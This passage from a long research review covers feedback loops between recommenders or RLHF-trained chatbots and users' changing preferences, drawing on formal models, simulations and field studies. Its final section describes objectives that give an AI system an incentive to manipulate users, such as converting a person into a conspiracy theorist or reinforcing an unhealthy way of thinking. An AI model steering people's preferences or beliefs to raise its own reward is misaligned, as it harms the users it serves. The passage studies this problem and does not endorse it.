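The average change is $\delta_a\,(2\sigma(u_t(a)) - 1)$. If the step $\delta_a$ is positive, interest rises on average when it is above zero and falls when it is below. With a step of 0.01, an interest of 1 typically grows to about 5 after about 490 showings, and the chance of a click rises from 73 to over 99 per cent. An interest of −1 typically falls to about −5 over the same number of showings.

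Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1, they eventually move further from their starting point than any limit one could name, even if they keep coming back. They are *strongly degenerate* if they move away for good:

$$\text{weak: } \limsup_{t\to\infty} \|u_t - u_0\| = \infty \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \lim_{t\to\infty} \|u_t - u_0\| = \infty$$

Weak degeneracy is a very mild condition. In the simulation, the steps ranged from −0.01 to 0.01, and a negative step means the user tires of what she clicks. Her interest then tends to move back towards zero, but it still counts as weakly degenerate because an extremely long run of lucky outcomes could move it any distance. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item becomes extreme in their simulation, but the formula implies this only for items with positive steps.

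A recommender moves a user's interests toward an extreme faster if it has exact information about them and always shows her favourites. The favourites get the most clicks, which raise her interest in them and keep them at the top of the list. This is the fastest way to reach an extreme only if the items for which her interest changes in the largest steps also reach the top of the list at some point, which Jiang and colleagues call the surfacing assumption.

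They compared five algorithms, each of which showed the user 5 of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. In a separate test, they added new items as time went on:

| Algorithm | Which items it shows | Speed of degeneration, 100 items | Growth in items that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest steps | Fastest | None tested |
| Oracle | Those with the highest current interest | Second | None tested |
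| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates in a random draw from its current beliefs | Third | Linear |
| Upper confidence bound | New items first, then those with a high or uncertain click rate | Fourth | Square-root |
| Random | Any five | Slowest | Square-root |

Every algorithm except the random one soon narrowed its recommendations to about five items. Random choice still drove interests apart, but more slowly, because it showed each item only about 250 times in 5,000 steps. An algorithm that never varied its choice would show the same five items 5,000 times each. Exploration therefore slows degeneration but doesn't stop it, as long as the set of items stays the same. A little exploration can also speed it up. When the researchers added a small random error to the Oracle's rankings, interests moved faster, because the errors led it to recommend items that shifted interests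 in larger steps than its initial favourites did. With larger errors, interests moved more slowly again.

The remedy is to stop showing each item after a while and keep adding new ones. With five places to fill per step and a limit of 50 showings per item, the system needs one new item every ten steps. In the test with new items, the pool reached 600 items after 10,000 steps with square-root growth and 50,100 with linear growth. Faster growth slowed the two oracles but didn't stop them, because they kept showing the same items.

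The remedy also depends on a user's interest in each new item starting fresh, independent of their interest in earlier items. A video platform gets thousands of new horror clips a day, but if the user's taste for horror in general is growing, all of those clips reinforce it.

### Similar behaviour from fixed tastes

Clicks can converge even if nobody's tastes change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who each chose one item at every step. The users knew their tastes almost perfectly but favoured items near the top of the list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it was about six times as appealing.

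The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender. They measured how much each pair's choices overlapped by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen, and compared the result with what ideal recommendations would have produced. When they trained the recommender once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When they retrained it at every step on all the data so far, users' choices became more and more alike, but users didn't get more value from them. The users who lost the most value tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of the users they were paired with.

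Narrowing behaviour is therefore poor evidence of narrowing taste, because the ranking alone can produce it. Each retraining then uses the resulting clicks as evidence of what people like. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data, in a way similar to inverse propensity weighting, could both make users' behaviour less alike and leave them better off. We would expect this to work in the simulation because tastes there were fixed, as the method assumes.

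### Predicting a shift before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before anyone deploys it. They train a network on logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and an assumed formula for how people choose converts these into a prediction of her next choice. To forecast her preferences under a new recommender, the researchers simulate the items it would show her, sample her predicted choices, add these to her history and repeat.

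They also need a standard for which shifts are acceptable. They use two reference points that they consider relatively safe: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if the recommendations were random. The penalised recommender earns reward when the items a user chooses would also appeal to these two versions of her. In simulation, the average totals over ten steps were:

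| Recommender | Value by her preferences at the time | Value by her initial preferences | Value by her preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best by the preferences it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. Whether such training gives a system a reason to change its users is a separate question. The penalised version unsurprisingly did well on the standards it was trained on, but the table also shows a 30 per cent drop in ordinary engagement.

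These results came from recommenders trained with the simulated users' true behaviour. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model of the users instead, its scores were inaccurate but still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. They had designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from shifting preferences, and their method assumes that engineers know how preferences lead to choices. Random recommendations are also an imperfect stand-in for no influence, since they can change people too. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured the extent of harmful influence on real users' preferences.

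### Evidence from real users

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements made viewing slightly less concentrated. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of each title's share of plays, fell by 1.2 per cent, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2 per cent.

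This is the opposite of what one would expect if better predictions quickly trapped people in a few favourites. All the researchers worked for Netflix, but the experiment was large and randomised. It compared two good recommenders and did not test having no recommender. A subscriber might also play more titles while her taste narrows to one genre. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate that a completely random recommender would reduce engagement by 16 per cent and barely increase the diversity of what people watch. By this estimate, Netflix's personalisation does little to narrow overall viewing.

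Evidence from YouTube is similar. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, Brown (2024) reports on a study of the site's recommendations. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, said that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than users typically do. This suggests that users' own choices account for much of the radical content they watch, but it doesn't explain how they came to want it.

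#### A feed that changed for weeks

A platform's failed attempt to get its users to go to sleep suggests that feedback loops do occur on real platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a Chinese short-video platform that recruited celebrities to tell viewers to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, the platform slightly boosted these clips in the rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

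Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in the boosted group and was still 3.6 per cent above the control group's level eight weeks later. The group's feeds had changed too, with larger shares of games, anime and sport. Luo and colleagues attribute this to exposure bias. The system had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that those users might like them. The campaign provided that evidence, and the system adjusted their feeds.

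The users' tastes might also have changed. To check, Luo and colleagues separated what the system offered from the share of it that people watched. The system increased its offers most in categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity content. People also watched a larger share of what it offered in almost every category, but this increase had no significant link to celebrity content. That fits a system that had become better at matching videos to users, though the researchers can't fully rule out a change in users' tastes.

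Only 18 per cent of the boosted group received a clip, so the estimated effect on people who saw one because of the boost is a 93 per cent rise in late-night use. An effect that large from a single video of under thirty seconds is startling, so the result calls for some caution and needs replication.

#### Ratings and attitudes

Liu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate the same 50 comics, from five series, on a nine-point scale. Forty people read the series in rotation and 38 read them in blocks of ten. The liberal political cartoons scored 0.57 points higher in rotation, and ratings of two other series also differed significantly. Ratings therefore depended on what people had just read, and this effect appeared within half an hour.

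People who read comics daily rated all five series higher when the comics were shown in blocks, while less frequent readers gave higher ratings when the series were rotated. Repetition therefore seems to have reduced the less frequent readers' enjoyment, which would work against a self-reinforcing loop. The groups were small (16 to 23 people each), and the experiment can't show whether any of these changes lasted until the next day.

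Political attitudes moved much less. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a copy of the YouTube interface, giving some participants more partisan recommendations than others. They found no detectable polarising effect on attitudes, which is good evidence against a short run of slanted recommendations radicalising people. Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of years of daily use. Attitudes to policies may also be more stable than tastes in videos.

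Together, the experiments provide good evidence that recommenders change what people see and watch, and some evidence that a brief change in exposure can alter a feed for weeks. None shows a lasting change of taste like that in Jiang and colleagues' model. A version of the randomised trial suggested earlier for chatbots would test this more directly. Two groups would use different recommenders for several months, then choose among the same items.

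### How much carries over to reward learning?

Reward models also learn from people's choices among options the system produced. In one stage of Anthropic's 2022 project, labellers usually saw only the best-scoring of 16 candidates for each response, so they couldn't choose any of the other 15. If a chatbot stops writing plain paragraphs, new labels will contain no evidence about whether people still like them.

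A language model assigns a probability to every response, so developers could in principle calculate propensities exactly. But the probabilities of individual responses are far too small to be useful. If each of the 200 tokens in an answer had a probability of 0.8, the whole answer would have a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Developers could instead weight labels by type of response. If 5 per cent of answers are plain paragraphs, each label on one would count 20 times. If the model never writes plain paragraphs, developers would have to produce some deliberately and add them to the comparisons.

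Side-by-side comparisons avoid one of the recommender's errors, counting items a person never saw as dislikes. Each label records that a person preferred one response to another that she also saw, so responses she wasn't shown are missing from the data. Thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users are more like clicks, because each user usually sees one answer and most answers get no rating.

Paid raters also differ from people scrolling through a feed. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a person who clicks on an item sees more of it and comes to like it more. A rater's choice helps train a reward model for everyone and usually has little effect on her own next task. Her ratings can still depend on what she has just read, as the crowdworkers' ratings of comics did, so randomising the order of comparisons helps. She may also use the same chatbot at home, where it can influence her tastes as much as any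 other user's.

Chatbots are also retrained less often than recommenders. Chaney and colleagues retrained their recommender at every step, and its users became more alike with each cycle. Llama 2 went through only five successive chat models. Fewer cycles give a system fewer chances to learn from its own effects, but they don't limit how much people change between cycles. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, users' interests drifted even under the random recommender, which never learned. A chatbot that stays the same for six months still exposes its users to one style of answer, and some of those users may label the responses that train its successor.

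## What happens when a model is trained on preferences it helped to form?

When a chatbot changes what its users like and its developer trains the next version on their labels, each version alters the preferences that the next one learns from. Over repeated rounds, these preferences may settle, move to an extreme or swing back and forth, depending mainly on how strongly people respond to what a model shows them. If they settle, the new labels agree with the model, and the developer can't tell from the labels how much the model shaped them.

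### Retraining until nothing changes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the mathematics that most later work uses. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges him more interest, for example, which makes default more likely. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data therefore computes

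$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data its own deployment produces would leave it unchanged.

Suppose people want 1 unit of some stylistic feature, such as headings, plus half the amount the current model shows them. If the model shows no headings, they want 1 unit. The developer learns this from their labels and trains a model that shows 1 unit, after which they want 1.5. Over the next two rounds the amount they want rises to 1.75 and then 1.875, and it keeps approaching 2. If a model shows 2 units, people want $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, so retraining changes nothing.

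The reward model now fits perfectly, since it predicts that people want 2 units and both old labels from this period and new ones show that they do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, compares stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model. Yet people want the second unit only because the model showed it to them. The developer could discover this by giving some users a model without headings, since those users would go back to wanting 1 unit. Collecting more labels from everyone else would not reveal it.

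Pooling the labels from every round equally only delays this outcome: the model is at 1.65 after ten rounds and still moving towards 2.

The result depends on people's responsiveness, which was 0.5 in this example:

| Responsiveness | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Grows steadily |
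| 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | Grows ever faster |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Alternates |

At 1 or more, the model never catches up with the preferences it creates. In practice the growth would stop, because an answer can hold only so many headings. The last row describes people who tire of whatever they see.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this threshold. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can move when the parameters move by one unit, $\gamma$ the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ the most that the loss's slope can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. (The last two letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) Retraining converges to a single stable model if

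$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With a squared-error loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition in the headings example is a responsiveness below 1, and the distance halves each round.

They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. This matters for RLHF because the Bradley-Terry loss flattens out when reward gaps are large, so its curvature has no positive minimum unless the developer limits the rewards or penalizes large weights. The loss of a large neural network also isn't convex. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which a feedback loop settles, but it doesn't guarantee that successive rounds of RLHF will.

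The basic framework also assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. But tastes probably carry over from one model to the next. If people in the headings example moved only halfway each round towards what they would eventually want, the process would still end at 2, but getting within 0.1 of it would take ten rounds instead of five. A developer who watched the first few rounds might mistake this slow movement for a trend in the wider culture.

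### The best predictor may exaggerate

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if its loss on its own data is lower than any other model's would be on theirs.

Their example of a biased coin can be adapted to choices between answers. Suppose a model predicts whether users will choose an answer with headings. Users lean towards headings on half of the prompts and equally far against them on the other half. Where they lean towards headings, if the model predicts that they will choose the headed answer with probability $0.5 + \theta$, they choose it with probability $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2\theta$. The stable model has $\theta = 0.25$. It correctly predicts 75 per cent on these prompts, and its average squared error is 0.1875.

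The optimal model has $\theta = 1/3$. It predicts 83 per cent when the true figure is 77, yet its average squared error is only 0.1833. Its exaggerated prediction pushes people towards more lopsided choices, which are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish this *steering* from *learning*, which means fitting existing data. "Optimal" refers only to the model's loss, so a performatively optimal model may influence people more than a stable one, as it does here.

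Ordinary retraining only learns at each step, because it treats the latest data as given. A developer can also recognise a stable model more easily than an optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that she can check stability with data from one deployment, but to confirm that a model is optimal she would need to know how people would respond to every alternative. The distinction matters less when people respond only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that for well-behaved losses, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$.

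### How an indifferent public acquires a favourite

The performative framework allows any kind of response and doesn't say how tastes change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, propose a specific mechanism. Each round has three steps:

1. **Curation.** The model produces $K$ candidates and a user picks one. Each output $x$ has features $\varphi(x)$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and users' preferences are a matching list of weights $w_t$. The reward is $r_t(x) = w_t \cdot \varphi(x)$, and the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to $\exp(\tau\, r_t(x))$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply users choose. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model.
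2. **Retraining.** The developer trains the next model on the picked outputs, possibly mixed with outside data such as real photographs or human-written text.
3. **Preference change.** Users' preferences move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the average features $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$ of the new model's output:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,w_t + \alpha\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

If picked outputs make up a share $\eta$ of the training data, the share of output $x$ in the next model is

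$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the mix of outside data, and $H_t(x)$ is the rate at which users pick $x$ divided by the rate at which the model produces it.

Suppose a chatbot writes headed lists 60 per cent of the time and plain paragraphs the rest. Its users don't care which they get, so $w_0 = (0, 0)$. A list has the feature vector $(1,0)$ and a paragraph has $(0,1)$. Let $K = 2$, $\tau = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with no outside data.

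In round 1 the users pick at random, so their picks have the same mix as the chatbot's output, and the next model still writes 60 per cent lists. But the users have now seen more lists than paragraphs. Their preferences move halfway from $(0,0)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$, which gives lists a reward of 0.3 and paragraphs 0.2.

In round 2, a user who sees one of each picks the list with probability $\sigma(2 \times 0.1) = 0.55$. Both candidates are lists 36 per cent of the time, and there is one of each 48 per cent of the time. The new share of lists is therefore

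$$0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.55 = 0.624$$

This larger share moves preferences further, to about 0.46 for lists and 0.29 for paragraphs, and the share of lists in round 3 is 0.664. If we continue the calculation, it reaches 97 per cent in round 8.

If the chatbot had started with 40 per cent lists, the same process would have ended with almost all paragraphs. The users had no initial preference, so the style that took over was whichever one the first model happened to use more. If their tastes had never changed, the share of lists would have stayed at 60 per cent.

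Wei and colleagues prove that without outside data, any one kind of output is a possible end point, where the model produces only that kind and users want only that kind. They also prove that such an end point attracts the system from nearby, as long as no other output has identical features. The proof uses a conservative range for "nearby". With the numbers above, it covers only chatbots that already write lists more than 98.9 per cent of the time. Lock-in from a small lead, as in the example, can happen well outside that range, but the theorem doesn't establish how often.

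### What outside data change

Suppose the developer now adds outside text that is half lists and half paragraphs. If this text makes up 20 per cent of each round's training data, neither format takes over completely. Lists settle at 83 per cent if they had the early lead, or at 17 per cent if paragraphs did. If the outside text makes up more than a third of the data, the chatbot returns to an even split from any starting point.

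Wei and colleagues prove in general that enough outside data leads to a single equilibrium. With $\tau = 2$, their sufficient condition allows only about one picked output in 30,000 training examples, whereas the example still has a single equilibrium with almost two in three. They describe the constants as worst-case and expect larger shares of picked outputs to work in practice.

A single equilibrium prevents an accidental early lead from deciding the outcome, but it also removes the influence of what users originally wanted. In the headings example, people always kept their own wish for 1 unit. Here, preferences keep moving until they match the model's average output, and the outside data determine that average. Whoever selects the outside data therefore helps determine what users end up wanting. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could filter out particular content,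 and they call for developers to be open about which features they choose to preserve.

RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model serves partly the same purpose as outside data. It keeps pulling the model towards the habits of an early model if every round starts from that one, but if each round starts from the latest model, the reference point changes every round. Text that chatbots haven't influenced is also hard to find, because people who use chatbots write much of the new text on the web. Older text avoids this problem but doesn't reflect recent changes in taste.

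### Tests with simulated users

Wei and colleagues tested their predictions with image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, trained on news items in four topics. They used one formula to pick the outputs and another to update the preferences, with no human participants.

When the simulated users initially wanted aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the main image model's output rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate instead when the users initially wanted cats. When half the training data was real photographs, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50 per cent of the output, and when 90 per cent was real, the classes stayed roughly equal. Sports stories passed 90 per cent of GPT-2's output within ten rounds. Most settings were run only once, though three repeats with another image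 model all ended at 58 to 59 per cent aeroplanes after ten rounds.

These experiments are better evidence about selection than about changing preferences. The users wanted aeroplanes from the start, and their preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output each round. After 20 rounds, the original preferences still had 82 per cent of the weight. Repeatedly training on what such users pick would fill the output with aeroplanes even if their tastes were fixed.

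When Wei and colleagues raised the adaptation rate to 30 per cent, lock-in slowed. The model's early output was evenly mixed, so it first weakened the users' preference for aeroplanes. Exposure strengthened that preference again only after aeroplanes had become common. Changing tastes can therefore delay lock-in or, as with the indifferent users above, cause it.

The researchers also chose outside data to keep four costly image classes above 8 per cent of the output. A mix designed for this purpose succeeded when it made up only a third of the data, whereas an even mix of real photographs failed even at half, though the designed mix cost about 7 per cent more to collect. The method worked less well for text. GPT-2 kept world news at 14 per cent, below the target of 15, even though the researchers had already adjusted the mix for the model's known errors.

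### When models train on each other's output

Developers also train on text from other companies' models that those companies have already adapted to their own users. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study pairs of models that learn partly from each other while users' preferences stay fixed. In earlier theory, more human selection always brings a single isolated model's output closer to what people want, but with two models it can move the output further away.

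One experiment used two image models with different simulated users. The first model's users liked warm colours, and the second's liked cool ones. Half of each model's training data was real, and half was synthetic images selected by these users. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the first model's usual 8,000. This raised the model's score with its own users when at most 30 per cent of its synthetic data came from the second model. Above that share, the extra images lowered the score because more of them reflected the other users' taste.

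Repeatedly exchanging data may also lower a model's score, apart from any conflict in tastes. In a mathematical simulation, extra selection for one model had a helpful direct effect on the other, but the repeated exchange distorted that effect and the other's score fell. The evidence from text is weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained one small language model to summarise and another to paraphrase, entirely on each other's data, and the models' scores on their own tasks barely changed.

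Outside data can also reflect another model's influence, since text that one chatbot didn't write may have come from a different one. A developer who collects more labels and sees users become less satisfied might therefore conclude that users' tastes have changed, when the cause is the influence of another company's model on the training data.

### Which parts of the loop have people observed?

For the loop to operate in a real chatbot, the model has to change what people think or like, and that change has to affect their labels. The developer then has to train on those labels and deploy a model that passes the change on. Developers already train and deploy in every round of RLHF, so the main uncertainty is whether the model changes people in ways that affect their labels.

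There is good evidence that AI writing tools can shift opinions, at least briefly. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar effect from autocomplete suggestions in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

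*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a reason for these shifts. People who write with an AI assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and extending the ideas it offers. But the two opinion studies used deliberately one-sided assistants and surveyed people about public issues straight after the writing task, so they don't show whether months of using an ordinary chatbot change what someone considers a good answer.

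People also adapt their behaviour to the model they are using. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that users reword their prompts to get better results and use a model less after seeing it make mistakes. The paper formalises a conversation as a process in which every prompt after the first depends partly on the model's earlier replies. A new model can therefore change the prompts in a preference dataset even if nobody's preferences change.

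#### Words that models and raters both like

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) examined whether human feedback explains why chatbots overuse certain words. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue medical abstracts. The version trained with human feedback used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, and the version without it used the word less than once per million. The researchers then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers technology companies often hire, and showed them pairs of abstracts. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the words overused by the feedback-trained model in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 usable choices.

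This links raters' taste to the model's vocabulary, but the preference is slight and doesn't show which came first. Chatbots had been spreading these words for years by the time of the experiment, so some participants may have liked them because of that exposure. Or the words may have sounded educated to raters before any chatbot used them.

Juzek and Ward describe the sudden rise of words such as "delve" in scientific English as unprecedented, and they cite a few studies of spoken language. Published papers are weak evidence that people have adopted a model's vocabulary, because a model may have written the sentences. Speech is better evidence if the speaker isn't reading a script. Even then, people may use a word more often without preferring answers that contain it. Juzek and Ward removed texts containing "delve" from their experiment because the word had become so closely associated with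 AI that it provoked a backlash.

#### Attachment to GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. About a week after the launch, it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier because of feedback that the model felt too formal.

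Here users judged a new model against an old one, and their judgments changed the new model, so this case covers more of the loop than the writing experiments do. But it does not show that GPT-4o had created the preference for its manner. People who already liked a warm style may have used it most, and GPT-5 may have been worse at things they had always valued. The protesters were also self-selected. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have needed data on the same users' preferences from before they began using GPT-4o.

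#### From exposure to labels

The evidence that exposure changes later preference labels is indirect. As described earlier, crowd workers who saw a language model's suggested labels shifted their own labels towards the suggestions, but that shows an influence during labelling, not a lasting change in taste. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judged frozen models more harshly over time, but their votes don't show whether exposure to better models was the cause.

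Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, come closest to studying the loop as a whole. They are concerned with beliefs instead of preferences, and their explanation is double counting. A user tells a chatbot what she believes, the chatbot learns from many such users, and she then treats its answer as independent confirmation. In their mathematical model, one AI system exchanges beliefs with $n$ people who don't talk to one another. If the system gives each person's belief a weight $\lambda_1$ and each person gives the system's belief a weight $\lambda_2$, everyone becomes confident in a false answer when

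$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Each full exchange multiplies the recycled confidence by the quantity on the left, whereas new evidence adds only a fixed amount per step. With 100 people and both weights at 0.12, the factor is 1.44, so early errors soon outweigh everything learned later. The threshold is a factor of 1, similar to the responsiveness of 1 in the headings example. Having millions of users does not guarantee that the factor exceeds 1, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give less weight to a belief when it comes from a larger group.

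Qiu and colleagues also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, although in some cases it increased over time. They call this the first real-world evidence of a feedback loop that reinforces users' beliefs. The timing fits their hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks. The messages also aren't preference labels, and the analysis doesn't trace any user's changed views into the training of a later model.

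Nobody appears to have observed the whole loop in one group of people. That would take a randomised trial of exposure like the one outlined earlier, plus a record of how the participants' labels changed the next model. A developer with these data could also estimate how responsive people are, and so learn whether its own loop is below the threshold at which retraining settles.

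## Does a fixed objective give an AI system reason to change its users?

In the feedback loops described so far, a model can change people's tastes even when this doesn't raise the score it is trained to maximise. The danger is greater when it does, because training then favours behaviour that changes people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out when an objective has this effect and whether a better objective could avoid it.

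### Whose evaluation counts?

Their model, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, adds the person to the things that actions can change. It represents her by a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a)$, and the system's action $a_t$ affects both the world and the person:

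$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same action can now have several rewards, one for each state the person might be in. Adding up rewards therefore requires first choosing which evaluations count. The model is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His rewards are:

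| Action | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, so it is unclear which policy the system should follow.

An obvious objective is *real-time reward*, which scores each action by the person's reward function at that moment. The totals then depend on how many steps the system plans for:

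| Steps | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first exposure scores -100 points and each later one scores 100. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing scores $10H$ and constant exposure scores $100H - 200$, so converting Bob gives the higher total when there are three or more steps.

Concluding that Bob is better off converted because 800 is more than 100 assumes that the two Bobs' numbers are on the same scale. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. Once influenced, she gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction by 5 points. But over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points, while influencing her until the last step earns 185. The gain comes entirely from the 20 points that the influenced version adds to both options. Comparisons made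 in one cognitive state can't measure those 20 points, because a constant added to every reward cancels out. A system could therefore gain from changing someone solely because of a number that none of her choices support.

Including the person's cognitive state $\theta$ in the description of the situation doesn't help. Including the time worked for the person who likes coffee at eight and tea at four, because a drinks machine can't change the time. If the system can change $\theta$, a single reward function $R(s,\theta,a)$ still requires a choice of which $\theta$ to use to evaluate each action. Using the current $\theta$ at every step gives real-time reward again.

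### Influence compared with doing nothing

To say that a system changed someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system always does nothing. The path of her cognitive states under that policy is her *natural reward evolution*, which corresponds to what earlier sections called exogenous drift. A policy $\pi$ influences her if it changes the probabilities of those paths:

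$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that maximises it influences the person. In Bob's case, real-time reward creates this incentive only when there are three or more steps.

This definition depends on which behaviour scores best. The system doesn't need to intend the influence or represent the person's mind, and side effects count. An objective that rewarded random behaviour would create an incentive if that behaviour happened to change people. Some earlier researchers used narrower definitions that exclude such accidents. Even when an incentive exists, training may not find the behaviour that maximises the objective.

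Inaction is hard to define for a real product. For a chatbot, it could mean refusing to answer, or never having been released, in which case people might use a search engine instead. In a news feed example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Keeping to the person's original preferences

An AI system can have reason to change its users even when its objective is fixed to the preferences they started with. This *initial reward* objective seems safer than rewarding the system by people's later preferences, which may encourage it to change them. Under it, the system leaves natural Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his reward function, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance and no longer wants them, the best policy under this objective is to convert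 him back.

This is *reward lock-in*. Periodically refitting the reward model may not end it, because if Bob is still converted, he would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues describe a more realistic case in which a developer fits a reward model to a therapy user's present preferences, then trains a chatbot for long conversations with him. If he currently approves of an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot would encourage it, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

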